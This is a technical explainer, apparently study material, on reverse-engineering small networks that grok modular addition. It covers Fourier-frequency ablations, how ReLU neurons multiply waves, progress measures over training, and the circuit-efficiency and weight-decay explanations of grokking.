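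The improvements have little practical effect. The original network already gives the right answer a probability of about 0.9999998, so a 70% fall in the loss changes none of its answers. The useful finding is that discarding almost all of the network's Fourier components does not make it perform worse. Balcells ran the strictest version of this test, keeping only the waves of a + b in the logits, and the loss over all pairs fell by a factor of about 190.

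The damage from removing a single key frequency also needs careful interpretation. Balcells removed the contribution of one group of neurons at a time, and the results appear below beside Nanda and colleagues' fits for the cosine and sine of the sum.

| Key frequency | Neurons tuned to it | FVE, cosine and sine of the sum | Loss without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44 | 93.2%, 93.5% | 0.0002 |
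| 35 | 93 | 96.8%, 96.5% | 0.0005 |
| 41 | 145 | 97.0%, 97.0% | 0.0019 |
| 42 | 87 | 96.4%, 96.4% | 0.0052 |
| 52 | 64 | 97.4%, 98.2% | 0.0244 |

All five losses are about a thousand times the baseline or more, which is why the frequencies look indispensable on a logarithmic plot. Yet even without frequency 52, the loss is 0.0244, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 98% for the right answer. Balcells therefore concludes that the network can do without any single frequency, while Nanda and colleagues call all five necessary components. Both descriptions are correct, because the network needs each frequency for its extreme confidence but can usually find the answer with four.

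Interference between the waves explains this, and also why frequency 52 matters most. If all the waves were equally strong, removing 52 would cut the right answer's lead over the runner-up from 2.41 to 0.76, a larger drop than removing any other wave would cause, because 52 lowers the scores of the candidates 16 places away. The size of a group of neurons is a poor guide to its importance. Removing the largest group, at frequency 41, does less than a tenth as much damage as removing 52.

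### A control with random frequencies

An ablation could do damage simply because of how much it removes, so the study plan recommends that students repeat the test with the same number of randomly chosen frequencies.

*Deconstructing Grokking* reports such a control on a network trained with the same architecture and modulus. Removing its three strongest frequencies reduced accuracy from 99% to about 1%, the level of random guessing, while removing three random frequencies lowered it by one or two percentage points.

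The comparison is weaker than it looks because removing the three strongest frequencies takes out about 80% of the signal, while removing three random ones takes out very little. The two ablations therefore differ in size as well as in target. The learner had planned to match them by strength, but no combination of the other frequencies adds up to 80%. The same objection applies to the 51 harmless removals in the paper, although they cover all the other frequencies and so clearly show which ones the network does not need.

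Keeping only the key frequencies partly avoids the problem, because the network still works after many components are discarded. Another way to avoid it is activation patching, which replaces a signal instead of deleting it. The researcher copies internal values from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the answer changes to match the first input. The learner copied values from 13 + 2 into the run for 19 + 31, checked how far the network's answer moved towards 15, and took the result as proof that the frequencies cause the answer. Patching leaves the amount of signal about the same, so a change in the answer must come from the signal's content.

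### Networks with other frequencies

Students who train their own network may find different frequencies from the original five. *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, another public reproduction, found 9, 33, 36, 38 and 55, with about 85% of the neurons tuned to a single frequency, much as in the original. The network in *Grokking on modular addition* uses 21, 26, 34 and 44. An earlier run with the same configuration, seed and data split used those four plus 6, and finished with a test accuracy of 99.84% instead of 100%. *Grokking on modular addition* attributes the difference to graphics chips adding rounded numbers in an order that can vary between sessions, which causes small differences that grow into a different solution over 40,000 epochs. Students can therefore check their method against the paper, but they have to find their own network's frequencies themselves.

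Nanda and colleagues repeated their ablations on the four networks trained from other seeds and found the same pattern each time. Removing all the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while keeping only those frequencies reduced it from about 0.2 millionths to about 0.06 millionths.

The formula for the logits fits some of the networks trained under other conditions less well. The paper reports that every network trained with weight decay that generalised uses some variant of Fourier multiplication. In most of these, the formula explains between 84% and 99% of the variance, but it explains only 63.9% in one network that was trained on 80% of the pairs and had just two key frequencies. In three networks trained with light dropout (switching off random neurons during training) instead of weight decay, it explains 71% to 74%. The evidence that these networks use Fourier multiplication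 is therefore weaker than it is for the network students usually examine.

Even in that network, it is hard to explain from the measurements above how neurons that receive waves in a and waves in b produce outputs containing products of the two. ARENA's materials give a rough argument for how ReLU does this and call it "handwavey". Balcells did not fully understand it and took the step on trust. Feucht raises a similar doubt, that the evidence shows the sum is present at the end of the network, which its correct answers already imply, but not how the neurons compute it. Attention can explain only some of the products, because heads 0 and 2 produce them only at frequencies 35 and 52. The products at 14, 41 and 42 have to come from the ReLU neurons.

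## How the ReLU layer multiplies

Researchers have worked out how ReLU units can multiply in networks slightly simpler than the one students reverse-engineer. In each case, a neuron adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*, and the bend in its nonlinear function mixes the two.

### A network that squares

The easiest case is a neuron that squares its input instead of applying ReLU. Since (u + v)² = u² + v² + 2uv, squaring the sum of two numbers gives twice their product, plus the unwanted terms u² and v².

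Gromov's hand-written network works this way. It has two layers and no attention, with separate input weights for a and b. Each neuron has a single frequency k (w stands for w_k below) and three phases: φ_a in its weights for a, φ_b in its weights for b, and φ_c in its output weights. With X = wa + φ_a and Y = wb + φ_b, the neuron's output is

(cos X + cos Y)² = 1 + ½ cos 2X + ½ cos 2Y + cos(X + Y) + cos(X − Y).

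The last two terms are the product 2 cos X cos Y in another form, and cos(X + Y) contains the angle w(a + b) that the algorithm needs. The neuron multiplies this output by cos(wc + φ_c) and adds the result to the logit of each candidate c. A product of two cosines equals half the cosine of the difference of their angles plus half the cosine of their sum, so the five terms become nine waves. Gromov requires φ_c = φ_a + φ_b, which gives the phases below. (The paper misprints the phases of the two 2b waves, and its last term.)

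| Angle of the wave | Strength | Remaining phase |
|---|---|---|
| w(a + b − c) | 1/2 | 0 |
| w(a + b + c) | 1/2 | 2φ_a + 2φ_b |
| w(a − b − c) | 1/2 | −2φ_b |
| w(a − b + c) | 1/2 | 2φ_a |
| w(2a − c) | 1/4 | φ_a − φ_b |
| w(2b − c) | 1/4 | φ_b − φ_a |
| w(2a + c) | 1/4 | 3φ_a + φ_b |
| w(2b + c) | 1/4 | φ_a + 3φ_b |
| wc | 1 | φ_a + φ_b |

Only the first wave, which peaks at the right answer, has the same phase in every neuron. If φ_a and φ_b are random, the other eight have different phases in different neurons and largely cancel. With N neurons, the first wave contributes N/2 to the right answer's logit, while the others typically add up to about √N. For 512 neurons, these contributions are 256 and about 23.

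Gromov's trained networks nearly meet the same phase condition, with φ_a + φ_b − φ_c clustered tightly around zero. They also reach perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the hand-written weights need, because training can adjust the phases to cancel better than random ones do. Gromov found that the hand-written weights still add correctly when ReLU replaces squaring, provided the network is wider, but did not prove it.

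### From squaring to clipping

ReLU can replace squaring because it contains a function that behaves like a square:

ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2.

The first half is linear. Given a wave in a plus a wave in b, it passes on a wave in a plus a wave in b, so it cannot create a product. The absolute value, like the square, gives x and −x the same result, and it has a similar effect on a wave:

cos² θ = 0.5 + 0.5 cos 2θ

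|cos θ| = 0.64 + 0.42 cos 2θ − 0.08 cos 4θ + …

Both functions double the angle, and the absolute value adds some weaker, faster waves.

To test this idea, He and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23, then replaced ReLU, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies, with other functions without further training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴, x⁸ and the exponential function. It fell to about 4%, the level of random guessing, with x or x³, which give opposite results for x and −x. The network therefore depends on the part of ReLU that treats x and −x alike, and the exact shape of that part matters little.

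### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues worked out the ReLU case directly in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024). They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and p = 59, and fixed its attention so that every head gives a and b equal weight. Their main network has key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Nearly every neuron has one main frequency, as in the modulus-113 network. Their derivation follows the neurons of one frequency through five steps.

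1. Because the attention is equal, a and b reach a neuron through the same weights and therefore with the same phase φ. Up to scale, the neuron's input is

 ½ cos(wa + φ) + ½ cos(wb + φ) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

2. The first factor is the same for every neuron in the group, so its size can move outside the ReLU. The neuron outputs

 |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · ReLU(± cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)),

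 where the sign is that of the first factor.

3. The output weights are a wave in c. In the trained network, its phase is almost exactly 2φ. Leaving out the common factor, the group therefore adds the following to the logit of c, where W_i combines the sizes of neuron i's input and output weights:

 Σ_i W_i · ReLU(± cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ_i)) · cos(wc + 2φ_i).

4. Now arrange the neurons by phase along an axis from −π to π. Each term in the sum is the area of a rectangle of width W_i, whose height is the value of a curve at φ_i. At frequency 12, neighbouring phases are 0.054 radians apart on average, or about 3 degrees, so the rectangles approximate the area under the curve. Engineers estimate integrals numerically in the same way.

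5. The exact area follows from a change of variable. Let θ = w(a + b)/2 + φ and D = w(a + b − c). With the plus sign, the ReLU term equals cos θ between −π/2 and π/2 and zero elsewhere, and the output weight is cos(2θ − D). Hence

∫ cos θ cos(2θ − D) dθ = cos D ∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ + sin D ∫ cos θ sin 2θ dθ = ⅔ cos D.

The second integral is zero because its positive and negative halves cancel. The minus sign shifts θ by half a turn, which shifts 2θ by a full turn and leaves the result unchanged.

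The group's contribution to the logits is therefore proportional to

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the wave that the algorithm needs. The output phase must be doubled so that the output weights pick out the part of the clipped wave that varies with twice the input's angle. The first factor is characteristic of the pizza algorithm, which relies on absolute values.

### How close the rectangles come

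Yip and colleagues measured the error of this approximation relative to the average size of the integral, so an error of 1 is no better than predicting zero every time. They computed the actual error for every input, then derived an upper limit on the error from the weights, without running through the inputs.

The curve's slope never exceeds 2, whatever a, b and c are, so at a distance d from φ_i the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2d. Adding up these worst cases gives the first term of the upper limit. This takes one pass through the list of neurons and covers all inputs at once. A second term allows for output phases that are not exactly 2φ.

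| Key frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proven upper limit | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

All the error bounds are below 1, so the integral explains part of the layer's behavior on every input, but they are at least ten times the actual error. When rectangles crowd together next to a gap, the two errors partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues found no computationally efficient way to account for this.

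The repeated analysis covered 151 networks trained from different seeds. Of these, 51 were excluded from the error calculations because at least one neuron had different main frequencies in its input and output weights. The other 100 networks had 358 frequency groups, 295 of which had every measured error below 0.1. For these 295 groups, the median upper bound on the integration error was 47% of the integral's average size. Numerical integration therefore describes most of the networks well, but not all of them.

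### Majority voting

He and colleagues explain the same cancellation as a majority vote. In their networks, a and b share input weights, so φ_a = φ_b = φ and Gromov's condition becomes φ_c = 2φ, the relation Yip and colleagues measured. The trained modulus-23 network satisfies this relation almost exactly. All 11 frequencies occur, the phases within each frequency group are spread nearly evenly around the circle, and the neurons have similar magnitudes.

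For the proof, He and colleagues switch to squaring neurons. One neuron's contribution to the logit of c is then proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

Each neuron contributes a score that favors the right answer, plus an error that depends on the neuron's phase φ. The network adds up these contributions, and the errors cancel when the group is balanced. A group is balanced if arrows of length 1, one per neuron, add up to zero when drawn at the angles 2φ and also when drawn at the angles 4φ. Three neurons with phases 60 degrees apart satisfy both conditions.

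If every frequency has the same number of balanced neurons of equal strength, the logits are proportional to

−1 + (p/2)·[c = a + b] + (p/4)·[c = 2a] + (p/4)·[c = 2b],

where a bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer, 2, scores 2.5. The candidates 3 and 1, which are 2 × 5 and 2 × 4 modulo 7, score 0.75, and the other four score −1. Scaling up the weights then brings the probability of the right answer as close to 1 as desired.

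He and colleagues also built predictors from 128 neurons of fixed strength to test how much variety in frequency and phase matters. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all of them. With every frequency but phases confined to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from random guessing among 23 answers.

The false peaks at 2a and 2b come from the shared weights. In the table of nine waves, the waves at w(2a − c) and w(2b − c) have phases φ_a − φ_b and φ_b − φ_a. With Gromov's separate phases, these differences vary across neurons, so the waves cancel in the sum. Shared weights make φ_a = φ_b, so both differences are zero in every neuron and the waves don't cancel.

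The networks of Yip and colleagues have the same weakness, since a and b share weights there too, and training partly repairs it. In about 84% of the neurons, the second-strongest input wave has twice the main frequency, and its phase is usually close to 2φ + π. Taken on its own, this wave passes through the linear half of ReLU and contributes a multiple of

−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)) = −½ cos(w(2a − c)) − ½ cos(w(2b − c)),

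which lowers the scores of 2a and 2b. Yip and colleagues describe the benefit differently: the correction supports the right answer when cos(w(a − b)/2) is close to zero and the main wave is weak. The two descriptions are algebraically equivalent.

It is less clear how training produces the second wave. An analysis of early ReLU training by He and colleagues predicts that a neuron's input weights pick up additional frequencies only at odd multiples of the main one, such as three or five times. The doubled frequency may therefore develop later in training, or depend on some feature of the transformer that their two-layer network lacks.

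### Which networks the accounts cover

| Account | Network | Modulus | Activation in the derivation | Activation in the trained networks | Frequencies used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov | Two layers, separate weights for a and b | 97 | Square | Mainly square | All |
| Yip and colleagues | One-layer transformer with fixed, equal attention | 59 | ReLU | ReLU | Usually 3 to 5 |
| He and colleagues | Two layers, shared weights for a and b | 23 | Square | ReLU | All |

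The accounts agree that a neuron adds two waves of the same frequency, that the even part of its activation function doubles the angle, and that the output phase equals the sum of the input phases. They also agree that the phases vary enough across neurons to cancel almost all the other terms. They describe this cancellation using random phases, an integral over all phases, or a balanced set of phases.

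None of the accounts was demonstrated on the modulus-113 transformer, whose attention depends on a and b. The constant half of each head's attention weight delivers the same sum of waves to the neurons as fixed attention would, so the ReLU layer probably multiplies in much the same way. But the varying part of the attention adds other products, which the integral does not include.

### What "fully reverse-engineered" can mean

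Gromov claims "complete interpretability" of what the network learned, and He and colleagues offer a "full mechanistic interpretation". Such claims can rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

A formula that fits the outputs, such as the sum of five cosines for the modulus-113 logits, is the weakest evidence of how the network computes them, because a good fit can point to the wrong mechanism. When Yip and colleagues fitted their network's logits, cos(w(a + b − c)) alone explained 98% of the variance, and including the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| lowered this to 86%. For the part of the logits that comes from the absolute-value half of ReLU, the fit explained 85% without the factor and 99% with it. Looking only at the final logits, one would conclude that the factor was absent, although the main computation contains it.

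A stronger test is to run the network, or one of its layers, on every possible input. This shows exactly what a small network does, but it can be done without understanding how the network works. Yip and colleagues therefore don't count a description of the MLP layer checked only this way as an explanation of its inner workings. They criticise earlier accounts on the same grounds, for using enumeration to establish that the layer doubles the angle. They also object that Gromov showed only that the trained weights are roughly single-frequency. This overlooks Gromov's measurements of the phases, although those measurements don't prove that the trained network computes its answers by the formula.

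Yip and colleagues propose a stricter standard, taken from earlier work by Jason Gross and others on networks that find the largest of several numbers. An explanation should allow a proof about the network's behaviour that takes less computation than trying every input. Such a proof must use structure in the weights, and the computation it saves measures how much of that structure the explanation captures. For p = 59, there are 3,481 input pairs, and the layer's input weights alone number 512 × 128, or 65,536. Trying every pair therefore takes on the order of 228 million multiplications. A proof whose length grows only with the number of weights plus the number of input pairs would take on the order of 69,000 steps.

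If the only goal is to check whether a network this small adds correctly, trying every input is better, because it gives exact answers while the short proof gives bounds about ten times too loose. The short proof becomes valuable when there are too many inputs to try. Yip and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a proof takes a great deal of manual mathematical work and say that the approach needs automated tools to be practical.

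Their own proof is also incomplete, because it bounds the error only for the absolute-value half of ReLU at each neuron's main frequency. A bound on the error in the final logits would also have to cover the linear half, the neurons' constants, the skip connections and the smaller waves.

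## Measuring progress during the long flat stretch of training

A student who has reverse engineered the finished network knows which waves it uses and what happens when they are removed. The student can apply the same operations to earlier checkpoints, from when the network still got unseen pairs wrong. Nanda and colleagues turned two of their ablations into progress measures, a term from earlier work by Boaz Barak and others. A progress measure changes smoothly while accuracy on unseen examples stays flat, and it is causally linked to the later jump in accuracy.

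### Four quantities to compute at each checkpoint

Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies are kept in its logits. At each checkpoint, the student repeats an ablation used on the finished network. The student takes the two-dimensional Fourier transform of each candidate answer's logits over all 12,769 input pairs, sets every component to zero except the constant and the waves of a + b at the five key frequencies, transforms back and computes the loss.

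Nanda and colleagues count 20 wave terms here, four products of a wave in a and a wave in b at each of five frequencies. The waves of a + b fill only ten directions among those 20, because cos A cos B and sin A sin B must enter with opposite signs. A student therefore has to choose whether to keep all 20 products or, more strictly, only the ten waves of a + b.

To compute excluded loss, the student removes the waves at the key frequencies and averages the loss over the 3,830 or so training pairs. A network that has only memorised already does badly on unseen pairs, so the student would learn nothing by removing the waves there. On training pairs, the loss is close to zero whether the network memorises or uses a general method, but removing the waves distinguishes the two. Memorised answers should be spread thinly over the whole Fourier basis. If they looked like random numbers, removing 10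 or 20 of the 12,769 components would take away less than 0.2% of their variance. A network that adds with waves would lose all the components it needs to find the answer.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, shows how far the weights concentrate on a few frequencies. The student takes the Fourier transform of the embedding, or of the neuron-logit map, and computes one size per wave. With the n sizes sorted from smallest to largest as x₁ to x_n, the coefficient is

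G = Σ_i (2i − n − 1) x_i / (n Σ_i x_i).

The Gini coefficient of the frequencies' sizes is 0 when all the sizes are equal and close to 1 when only one frequency is nonzero. If five of the 56 frequencies were equally strong and the rest were zero, it would be 1 − 5/56, or about 0.91.

The student computes the sum of the squares of all the network's weights. Weight decay reduces this sum, and once the training loss is close to zero, little counteracts it. The table gives the values to expect from a network that uses only one of the two methods.

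| Measure | Only memorisation | Only waves | Knowledge the student needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | About 4.73, as in random guessing | Close to zero | The key frequencies |
| Excluded loss | Close to zero | 4.73 or worse | The key frequencies |
| Gini coefficient | Low | Up to about 0.9 | That waves are the right basis |
| Sum of squared weights | Larger | Smaller | Nothing |

### Three phases

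Nanda and colleagues plotted all four quantities for their main network and divided the run into three phases, followed by a stable stretch. The files that Balcells's code downloads include a checkpoint from every hundredth epoch, which gives a student about 14 snapshots of the first phase, 80 of the second and 46 of the third.

Until about epoch 1,400 the network memorises its training examples. Training loss and excluded loss fall together, so the network is fitting the examples without the five frequencies it will later depend on. Restricted loss and test loss stay high, and the Gini coefficient hardly changes.

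From epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, training loss stays close to zero and test loss stays high. But excluded loss climbs throughout, so the training answers depend more and more on the key frequencies. Restricted loss starts to fall, and so does the sum of squared weights. Nanda and colleagues call this phase circuit formation, a circuit being a part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation. They also fitted the strength of each of the five cosine waves in the logits at every checkpoint, and found that these grow smoothly too.

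Cleanup lasts from epoch 9,400 to about epoch 14,000. Excluded loss levels off, because the memorised part contributes little by then. Restricted loss keeps falling, the sum of squared weights drops sharply, and the Gini coefficient rises sharply as the remaining frequencies fade from the weights. Test loss finally falls, and test accuracy jumps.

Nanda and colleagues were surprised to find that accuracy on unseen pairs jumps only after the network has built the general method. During circuit formation, the network's logits combine the outputs of the general method and of memorisation, and on unseen pairs the memorised part adds large scores for wrong answers. When the researchers kept only the key frequencies in the logits, accuracy rose earlier than it did for the full network. The network could already add, but weight decay still had to remove the memorised part that hid this.

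The same pattern appeared in the four networks trained from other seeds, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times in each. The boundaries in a student's own run will probably not fall at 9,400 and 14,000. The most useful control is a network trained without weight decay. It never generalised and its excluded loss never rose, so the measure correctly showed no hidden progress.

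The Gini coefficient is less dependable, because a network can generalise and still have a low value. Across the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay under other conditions, the coefficient for the neuron-logit map ends between 0.68 and 0.91. In networks trained with dropout, which also generalised, it ends between 0.45 and 0.56, and the coefficient for the embedding ends between 0.19 and 0.26.

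### What the measures cannot predict

Restricted and excluded loss depend on the key frequencies, which the student finds in the finished network. At epoch 5,000 of a new run, nobody knows which five of the 56 frequencies the trained network will use. The student can therefore use these measures to trace a run's progress only after training has finished.

A footnote to the paper gives a partial remedy. The student computes the excluded loss 56 times at each checkpoint, removing one frequency each time, and takes the largest value. Nanda and colleagues report that the resulting curves look broadly similar. This version doesn't require knowing the key frequencies, but it still depends on the assumption that the network adds with waves, which the researchers learned by reverse engineering a trained network. The Gini coefficient depends on the same assumption, and it rises mostly during cleanup,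 too late to give much warning.

Even perfect knowledge of the frequencies would not let a researcher predict when test accuracy will jump. Restricted loss falls for thousands of epochs beforehand, and no known value of it marks the point at which the network will start to generalise. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a theory of this threshold, and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task and took a lot of manual work to develop.

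Splitting the loss into parts is a cruder method, but it carries over to other tasks. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, with new random examples at every step. The loss curve has several small bumps, each appearing as the network learns one of the six digits of the answer. One digit, learned at around step 270, leaves no visible bump in the average because it overlaps with the end of another. It shows clearly when each digit's loss is plotted separately, which requires no knowledge of the algorithm.

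### How much is there at the moment of memorisation

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) looked for the general method even earlier, in networks that had only just memorised their examples. The networks learn addition modulo 97 from 30% of the pairs. They have one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons, no attention, and separate input weights for a and b. In the finished networks, most neurons have a single frequency, and the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases, the relation Gromov had found. The input weights are close to square waves, which jump between one high and one low value, rather than the smooth cosines described in earlier work.

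To test how much of the algorithm a set of weights contains, Swaroop rebuilt the network from one frequency and three phases per neuron. The frequency is that of the strongest wave in the neuron's weights for a, and the phases are those of the strongest wave in each of its three weight lists. The rebuilt network has perfect square waves as input weights and perfect cosines as output weights, with every neuron at the same strength and the constants set to zero. It can add if the frequencies and phases are right.

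Swaroop applied this to networks trained on clean labels and to networks trained with some labels replaced by random wrong ones. The figures are averages over 15 seeds. "At memorisation" means when training accuracy first reached 99%.

| Networks | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Accuracy after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, at memorisation | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| 30% wrong labels, at memorisation | 0.10% | 67.6% |
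| Clean labels, end of training | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 30% wrong labels, end of training | 0.40% | 95.8% |

The paper's abstract leads with the last row, in which networks scoring 0.40% yield 95.8%. Those networks never generalised even after long training, so the figure is weak evidence of what a network contains before it groks. The first row is directly relevant, since it shows that a network that gets essentially every unseen pair wrong already holds enough of the right frequencies and phases for 85% accuracy.

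The rebuilding itself supplies much of the structure, including the shape of the waves, the matching frequencies within each neuron and the equal strengths. Swaroop rebuilt networks from random weights to check whether this alone could produce the result, and accuracy was about 1 in 97. The phases must therefore come from training. The strengths, however, are not ready at memorisation. When the rebuilt networks used the strengths and constants that the real networks had learned, accuracy fell to between 37% and 63%.

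The accuracy of 0.00% is below the 1% of random guessing, probably because of how the addition table is structured. Each answer occurs exactly once in every row and column, so the right answer for an unseen pair (a, b) never occurs in the training data with the same a or the same b. A network that has learned which answers go with each number will therefore favour answers that are certain to be wrong.

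Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an existing algorithm. The evidence supports this for these small networks, except those that use tanh in place of ReLU, where the same rebuilding gave about 1%. The conclusion also fits the account of Nanda and colleagues, though it puts the start of circuit formation earlier. Their measures track whether the network uses the waves for its answers, and a faint but correctly arranged set of waves would barely affect restricted loss. The networks with wrong labels also show that a latent algorithm does not mean grokking will follow. They had to keep memorising to fit the random labels, so cleanup could not take place and the waves stayed hidden to the end of training.

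### Circuit efficiency

Progress measures describe how one method replaces the other, but not why a network that already gets every training pair right would change its method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces larger logits from weights of the same total size. Lowering the loss increases the logits while weight decay shrinks the weights, and together they shift weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one.

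They illustrate this with a model made of two look-up tables, each with an adjustable strength. The general table gives the right answer for every pair. The memorising table gives the right answer for training pairs and a confident wrong answer for the others, so the tables' strengths add up on training pairs but work against each other on unseen ones.

Suppose the memorising table has strength 12 and the general one has strength 8. The right answer to a training pair then leads by 20. On an unseen pair the wrong answer leads by 4, and with 113 candidates the right answer has a probability of about 2%. If the two strengths gradually trade places, the lead on the training pair stays at 20, so the training loss doesn't change, while the probability of the right answer on the unseen pair rises to about 98%. Most of that rise happens around the point where the strengths are equal, so a gradual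 change inside the network shows up in its outputs as a flat line followed by a jump.

Varma and colleagues found that this model groks only if it has both a general circuit and a memorising one, and the general one is more efficient but slower to learn. When they made the general circuit less efficient, test loss never fell. When they let both circuits learn at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss.

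Whether the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising circuit depends on the number of training examples. The general circuit needs no extra weight for an additional example because it already gives the right answer, while the memorising circuit needs more for nearly every new one. With very few examples, memorising takes less weight, and at some critical size the two circuits are equally efficient. A network should grok if its training set is larger than this, and otherwise it should keep memorising. The strength of weight decay should affect the speed of the change but not the critical size.

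Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers with p = 113:

- **Efficiency.** They obtained purely memorising networks by training on random labels, and purely general ones by training on large shares of the table. For logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the training set grew. The general networks needed the same weights at every size, with considerable variation between seeds.
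- **Ungrokking.** They trained a network on the whole table until it was always right, and then continued training on a small part of the table. Below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining pairs collapsed to nearly zero. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided.
- **Semi-grokking.** They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with late but only partial generalisation, and one example settled at 83%. The theory allows this outcome without requiring it.

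Ungrokking is the strongest of these results, because nobody had reported it before and the theory predicts where it should happen. Slow learning also cannot explain it, since the network had already learned the general method before losing it.

The semi-grokking runs also help explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise within 40,000 epochs when trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs (about 1,280 or 2,550 examples). Varma and colleagues' estimate of the critical size falls between these two sizes. The network trained on 20% may have needed more time, since some semi-grokking runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully.

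The networks with modulus 53 grokked only under stronger weight decay, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. Nanda and colleagues suggest that with only about 840 training pairs the memorising solution is small, so stronger weight decay is needed to favour the general one. But if the critical size does not depend on weight decay, the stronger setting can only have sped up a change that would have happened anyway. A much longer run at the original setting would show which explanation is right.

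### Why the waves grow slowly, then quickly

Varma and colleagues leave open why the general circuit is slower to learn. Part of an answer comes from the equations with which Wang and colleagues explain why training selects waves at all. As described earlier, the gradient at the start of training acts on each frequency separately. For one neuron and one frequency, the equations are approximately

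du/dt = C w v̄ − λu,  dv/dt = C w ū − λv,  dw/dt = C u v − λw.

Here u, v and w are complex numbers that give the strength and phase of the wave in the neuron's weights for a, its weights for b and its output weights, respectively. A bar reverses the sign of the phase, C is a constant, and λ is the weight decay.

Each strength grows in proportion to the product of the other two. If all three have the same size m, and the output phase is the sum of the input phases, the system reduces to

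dm/dt = C m² − λ m.

When m is small, its square is tiny, so the wave grows very slowly at first and then faster and faster. It grows only if m starts above λ/C; below that threshold, weight decay makes it die out. The equations also drive the output phase towards the sum of the input phases, which is the arrangement that addition requires.

Nanda and colleagues speculated that a circuit with several parts develops slowly at first because each part is useful only when the others are present, so early improvements to any one part hardly lower the loss. Varma and colleagues used the same effect to make the general circuit develop slowly in their model. They represented each circuit's strength as the product of two weights and started the general circuit with a smaller weight.

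Wang and colleagues checked the theory on networks with 2,000 neurons and p = 113, after replacing a tenth of the training labels with random ones. The outcome depended on weight decay:

| Weight decay | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all training labels, including the random ones; 0% on unseen pairs |
| 0.0001 | Fits all training labels, including the random ones; almost 100% on unseen pairs |
| 0.0005 | Generalises and gives up the random labels |
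| 0.001 | Fails to learn |

These weight decay values are not comparable with the value of 1 in the standard run because the training procedure applies weight decay differently. Wang and colleagues needed values about 1,000 times larger to reproduce the results with the standard method. In the networks that generalised, most neurons shrank to zero, and the few that grew each had one dominant frequency. The correct examples supplied nearly all the force behind that growth.

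The theory also explains why, in the first hundred epochs, the loss on randomly labelled examples falls faster than the loss on correct ones. Early in training, two examples that share a number and an answer reinforce each other. A correct addition table has no such pairs, because each answer occurs once per row and once per column, but random labels create them. If a tenth of a full table has random labels, a randomly labelled example has about two such partners on average, and a correctly labelled one has about 0.2.

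The approximate gradient has a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the true one. The theory also predicted the final frequency of neurons with 93% agreement, but this was in a network with 50 neurons and a modulus of 7, where only about half the neurons settled on a frequency. A modulus of 7 has only three frequencies, so random guesses would agree about a third of the time.

The derivation relies on the curvature of the activation function at zero, where ReLU has a corner, so the main experiments use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. ReLU networks behaved similarly. The networks trained on 80% of the pairs, a share at which the modulus-113 transformer generalises with no delay. The theory therefore explains the choice of waves and their slow start much better than it explains the long delay before generalisation when training on 30% of the pairs.

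The approach could reduce the problem of hindsight because it finds the right basis before training begins. Wang and colleagues tried it on exclusive or, which compares two numbers binary digit by binary digit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. For the numbers 0 to 63, the theory predicts that neurons will settle on the Hadamard basis, a set of lists that contain only +1 and −1. In the trained networks, neurons did concentrate on single members of that basis. A student could then use the share of such neurons as a progress measure for exclusive or without first reverse engineering a trained network. The measure would still not predict when the jump will come.

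### Grokking without weight decay

Nanda, Varma, Wang and their colleagues attribute grokking to weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks needed some form of regularisation to grok, and they grokked later with less weight decay. (Their appendix gives about 3,000 epochs for a weight decay of 0.3 and 20,000 for 3.0, which contradicts the text around it, so the two figures are probably swapped.) Dropout worked in place of weight decay, with all three seeds grokking at each of two settings. ℓ1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, never worked. Yet Gromov's network, trained with a squared-error loss, grokked without regularisation. Varma and colleagues concede that such cases make their explanation incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent itself mildly favours efficient circuits.

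Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace much of the disagreement to rounding. Once a network gets every training pair right, it can lower its loss without learning anything by scaling up all its logits by the same factor. With 113 candidates, doubling the correct logit's lead over the others from 10 to 20 changes no answer but cuts the loss from about 0.005 to about 0.0000002. They found that after memorisation the updates align strongly with the direction that scales up the logits, and they attribute the delay in generalisation to this alignment.

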